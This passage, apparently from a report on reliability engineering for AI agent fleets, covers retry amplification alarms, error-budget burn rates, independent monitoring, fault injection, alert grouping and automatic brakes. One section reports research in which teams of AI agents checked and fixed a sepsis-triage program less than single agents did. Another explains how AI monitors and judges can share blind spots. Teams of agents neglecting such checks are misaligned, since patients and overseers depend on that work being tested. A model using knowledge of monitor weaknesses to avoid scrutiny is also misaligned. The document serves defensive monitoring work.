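In the example, the share of retries crosses its threshold first, but staff may still misread it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* warns that people looking at a graph of retries during an outage can mistake the retries for a symptom when the retries are making the outage worse. An alarm message that includes the extra load from retries (by minute 2, 660 lookups per minute, compared with 10 normally) would make that mistake less likely.

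### Alarms on amplification and on work without results

Lookups per customer is an amplification factor. If the number of customers doubles, lookups double too and the ratio stays near ten. It rises only when each customer causes more lookups, so an alarm on it won't go off just because there are more customers, as an alarm on traffic would.

The best evidence on AI systems comes from Zhang and Wang's overload tests, in which the work created per call separated the servers that recovered from those that got stuck. They found this afterwards from recorded runs, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms an alarm based on this measure would raise on a live service.

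The threshold is hard to choose because a new version of an agent may make 20 lookups where the old one made 10, just to check its work more carefully. Google found that counts like this can change suddenly with a software release, and prefers to measure the computing time each request uses. Measuring computing time matters even more for a language model, because one call with a 100,000-token prompt can use far more of it than a hundred short calls. An operator could compare computing time per customer with the previous week's figure for the same kind of question, and reset the baseline after each planned release.

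A mathematical model can also suggest where the danger starts. Alvaro and colleagues modeled the server in their retry simulation and found that its queue starts to grow instead of draining at around 65 waiting requests. Simple arithmetic gives a tipping point of 90, but the model's is lower because service times vary and some requests time out early. An alarm set at 80 would seem safe by the simple arithmetic but go off too late. The model maps these tipping points within milliseconds, whereas a load test can take a day.

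Some faults cause no extra work. An agent that gets half a sales table and reports the wrong total doesn't retry anything. The operator therefore also needs an alarm on activity per correct result, such as lookups per correct answer. In the example, this alarm goes off at minute 4, two minutes after the amplification alarm, because someone or something has to judge the answers first. If agents made no retries but half their answers were wrong, the amplification alarm wouldn't go off, but lookups per correct answer would double to 20.

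As with reversal rates, the two measurements have to cover the same customers. Otherwise a sudden rush would set off a false alarm, because lookups rise two minutes before correct answers do. A short-term rise in results can't rule out a failure. In simulations by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a surge that did no lasting damage briefly raised goodput, while a larger one made the backlog grow indefinitely.

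### Error budgets and burn-rate alerts

Alarms also have to go off for serious failures but not for blips. Google's engineers do this with a service level objective (SLO), a target such as "99% of customers get a correct answer within two minutes, measured over 30 days". The remaining 1% is the error budget, the number of failures the operator will accept. The example fleet serves 4.32 million customers in 30 days, so its budget is 43,200 failures.

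The burn rate is how fast the service is using up this budget:

burn rate = share of customers failed / (1 − target)

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. If 2% of customers get no correct answer, the burn rate is 2 and the budget lasts 15 days. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* gives a formula for the alarm threshold:

threshold = (hours in the SLO period × share of budget used) / hours in the alarm window

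Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends calling an engineer immediately when a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget in an hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the alarm threshold is 720 × 0.02 / 1 = 14.4 times the hourly rate that would use up the budget in exactly a month. For the fleet, that means 864 failed customers within an hour.

| Budget used | Long window | Short window | Threshold | Response |
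|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Call an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Call an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

The alarm sounds only when the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both windows. The long window filters out brief spikes, and the short one stops the alarm soon after a repair. With the long window alone, the alarm could continue for almost an hour after the problem ended. A simpler alarm that goes off whenever the last ten minutes fall below target could sound 144 times a day for a service that still meets its monthly SLO.

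This alarm is the slowest in the example. With 95% of customers failing, the one-hour average takes about nine minutes (14.4 × 0.01 × 60 / 0.95) to reach the threshold, and the cascade's gradual start and the delay in checking answers add several more. The alarm is better at catching small, persistent faults. If a fault gave 2% of customers a wrong answer, lookups per customer would not change, but the three-day alert would go off.

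#### Where burn rates mislead

Counting automated tasks together with customer requests can hide an outage. Suppose the fleet's software also completes 9,900 scheduled stock checks a minute, all successfully, and the SLO covers all tasks. If every customer request then failed, only 100 tasks in 10,000 would fail. That is a burn rate of 1, which is too low to trigger a call to an engineer. The stock checks therefore need their own SLO. Probes do too, since Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that real users see.

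A burn-rate alarm can fail on an AI service with a low accuracy target. The burn rate can't exceed 1 / (1 − target), so for a service that aims to be right 90% of the time it can't exceed 10, and the alarm set at 14.4 would not go off even if every answer were wrong. Any target below about 93% has this problem, and many tasks that people give to agents are hard enough to need a target that low. For those tasks, the operator has to use a lower threshold.

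Grading errors can also make the budget appear to be used up. If an AI grader wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, a fleet with no real failures and a 99% target shows a permanent burn rate of 5, close to the six-hour threshold. The correction for grader error described earlier helps, but it has to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

Small services receive too few requests for a stable error rate. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of its monthly error budget for a 99.9% target. Google's suggestions include adding artificial requests, combining related services, and asking whether a single failure justifies waking someone.

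### A monitoring path that doesn't share the fault

An alarm is useless if the fault that should trigger it also disables it. Google describes servers that use the same pool of workers for health checks and ordinary requests. When the pool is exhausted, the checks fail too. Other programs then treat the servers as dead and send their traffic to the remaining servers, which overloads them.

For the customer-service fleet, the test questions should arrive through the same channel as customers' messages, because otherwise they would miss the faults customers run into. The rest of the monitoring should be separate from the fleet. If the results waited in the fleet's queue, staff would learn much later what happened at minute 4. If the same model wrote and graded the answers, it might accept its own mistakes. And if the monitor used the fleet's password for the order system, an expired password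 could stop both, much as one macOS restriction blocked both Wu's backups and the tools for diagnosing them.

The alarm should also go off when reports stop. If the monitor is due to report every minute, staff should treat three minutes of silence as a failure. This check costs little, but separate servers, models and credentials cost more. A monitor with its own access to customer records also gives attackers another system to break into. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners already find comprehensive monitoring expensive, especially for long agent tasks.

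### Planting faults to test the alarms

An alarm may be silent because nothing is wrong or because it is broken. The operator can find out by causing a fault on purpose, which is how Wu discovered the checks that ran empty commands.

The shop could test the alarm by setting up a copy of the order system that refuses 40% of lookups and sending test customers to it. Lookups per test customer should rise to about 16.6, and the alarm should reach a named person within a minute or two. If the alarm doesn't reach them in that time, the shop finds out without harming anyone.

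If the alarms catch all of 20 planted faults, the operator can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 14% of faults of that kind, but the test doesn't measure how often they miss other kinds. Wu planted 16 faults in a single personal assistant, one of the few published examples of such a test on an AI system.

For ordinary services, Google also recommends testing on a small share of live traffic. Engineers can remove servers quickly or slowly, cut off a whole cluster, or make a supporting service stop responding. They should check whether the system recovers on its own when load returns to normal; the model servers with collapsed caches did not. Live tests can hurt real users, so Google advises keeping extra capacity ready in case the automatic protections fail.

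### Grouping duplicate alerts

By minute 15 of the example, one fault has set off five alarms. If each agent had also raised an alert whenever the checking program found a wrong answer, staff would have received 879 more. Even well-designed alarms overlap. Google notes that a service that uses 10% of its monthly error budget in five minutes triggers several burn-rate alerts at once, unless the monitoring software suppresses the duplicates.

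The usual remedy is to combine alerts that share a cause into one message with a running count. Software rarely knows the cause, so it has to group alerts by something it can observe, such as time or component. Grouping by time alone is risky. GitHub's faulty merges on 23 April began two minutes after an unrelated network fault, so a time-based rule could have grouped any alert about the merges with those for the network fault, which engineers were already fixing. Grouping by component and symptom keeps the two problems separate, but the operator then needs an up-to-date map of which components depend on which.

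Having fewer thresholds helps too. For a service with 100 types of request, Google advises against setting a separate threshold for each type and sorts them into about five groups instead. These range from logging in, with a target of 99.99% availability, to background work that no user sees, which has no target.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

People can't read thousands of agent transcripts a minute, so operators use AI models as monitors. The main danger is that the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agents. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share m of faults, and the correlation between their misses is r. The share that both miss is:

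m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Two monitors that each miss 20% of problems will together miss 4% if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will together miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second monitor adds nothing. Operators rarely know the correlation, but it is probably higher when both monitors are versions of the same model or read the same evidence. For example, a second agent may well approve an apology about a missing order if it also reads ten messages saying "please try again". The program that compares replies with the warehouse's records doesn't have this weakness.

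#### Checking in teams of agents

Agents may also check less because they work in a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that a group of agents can behave worse than the same model does alone (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues later looked for the reason and for remedies (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

In the main experiment, agents received 400 synthetic patient records and wrote a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.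 The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose between them.

Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager split it into eight parts for eight coders that couldn't message each other. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. Srinivasan and colleagues tried five models, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement. The table gives averages across the models, compared with the basic team.

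| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could edit any file. The document was a set of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible.

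To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 1,054 runs and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, agents in basic teams did all three less often. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the average advantage of working alone from 24 points to 4. The document, by contrast, hardly changed how often agents tested the program and probably made them more cautious from the start.

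The researchers ran the different arrangements as an experiment, so the effect of a safety lead on this task is causal. The explanation for the effect is less certain, because nobody controlled which teams tested their program. The size of the effect varied widely between models. With Mythos Preview, the basic team's share of cases caught was 59 points lower than the single agent's, and adding a safety lead raised it by 79 points, but with Opus 4.1 the lead made no difference.

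On another task, which was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, adding a safety lead alone raised the score by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Adding both the lead and the document raised it by 8.5. The sepsis score also rewards excessive caution, because a program that treats everyone catches every case, and 31% of the sepsis runs had a perfect score. All the models came from Anthropic, which supported the research.

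A further set of tests, on consulting proposals, shows that agreement between AI judges can prove little. Two Claude models of different sizes graded 9,793 proposals for ethics, and their scores correlated at 0.95. The scores were therefore unlikely to be random, but two models from one family could agree because they share a blind spot.

Each alarm should have a clear owner. Participants in NIST's workshops asked who is responsible for fixing a problem once monitoring finds it, and what the plan is when an anomaly appears. In the customer-service fleet, an alarm sent to a shared channel read by 20 agents may get no response. It should go to one named person or agent with the authority to stop the fleet, and to a second if the first does not reply. The experiment supports this only indirectly because it tested teams building software rather than responding to alarms.

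### Automatic brakes and false triggers

A cascade can grow faster than people can respond to alarms, so operators also let software slow the system down. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given time. A circuit breaker stops all calls to a failing service for a while, then lets a few through to see whether it has recovered. A pause stops the fleet from taking on new work. Microsoft distinguishes limits on traffic entering a system, moving within it and leaving it, and advises placing each one where it directly controls the load. In the example, the limit belongs between the agents and the order system. Limiting customers' messages would do little good, because their number never changed.

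Google's version lets each client slow itself down. It counts the requests it has attempted in the last two minutes and the number that the server accepted, and blocks new ones with this probability:

(attempted − 2 × accepted) / (attempted + 1), or zero if that is negative

If the server accepts 200 requests out of 1,000, the client blocks about 60% of new ones before they reach the network. Like an alarm, this safeguard depends on accurate signals. It would never engage in the example, because the order system's refusals carry success codes and the agents' software would count every one of them as accepted.

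#### The cost of braking by mistake

Limiting retries to one for every ten first attempts is one of the best-tested ways to restrain retry traffic. Google calculates that such a limit cuts the worst-case growth in traffic from almost three times to 1.1 times, and it restored service in tests on overloaded model servers. But if the 20% refusals in minute 1 had been brief and harmless, the limit would have left far fewer customers with correct answers. With up to six attempts per lookup, nearly all 100 customers would have got one. With the limit, agents could have retried only 100 of the 200 failed lookups, and 80 of those retries would have succeeded, so 12% of lookups would still have failed. Each customer needs ten successful lookups, which has a probability of 0.88^10, so only about 28 customers would have got a correct answer.

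The operator can apply the limit in a way that reduces the damage. If agents spent their retries first on the customers with the fewest failed lookups, about 64 customers would get a correct answer. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* similarly recommends that an overloaded service give errors to a consistent group of clients so that the others still get good service.

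A pause is more disruptive. If software stops the fleet for ten minutes, 1,000 customers wait. If nobody stops the cascade for 30 minutes, about 2,500 customers get no correct answer. If waiting is as bad as a wrong answer, and the pause prevents all the wrong answers, pausing does more good than harm only when at least 40% of the alarms that trigger it are real. Sending waiting customers to human staff would lower that threshold, provided there are enough staff.

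False triggers can go unnoticed for a long time. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes emergency rules against abuse that stayed in place after the attacks and began to block legitimate visitors, a problem GitHub learned of from users. According to a summary by sysdesign-wiki (2026), the rules blocked the 0.5–0.9% of requests with suspicious technical fingerprints that also matched patterns of behaviour on GitHub. Plushcap puts the wrongly blocked requests at 0.003–0.004% of all traffic, far too few to show up in an overall error rate. Such mistakes would be easier to find if every emergency rule had an expiry date and a separate count of the people it blocks.

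Protections that rarely activate may not work when the operator needs them. Google therefore advises regularly running a few servers close to overload, raising an alarm when too many servers enter a reduced mode, and keeping a quick way to switch off complicated protections.

Restarting the agents after a pause also takes care. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 probably won't stop the crashes, because most of the servers are already down. If only a tenth are healthy, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000. Customers also keep writing during a pause, unlike traders when an exchange halts a whole market. After ten minutes, 1,000 customers are waiting. If the agents took them all at once, the order system would receive 10,000 lookups, ten times what it normally gets in a minute. The fleet therefore has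 to restart gradually, with the retry limit still on.
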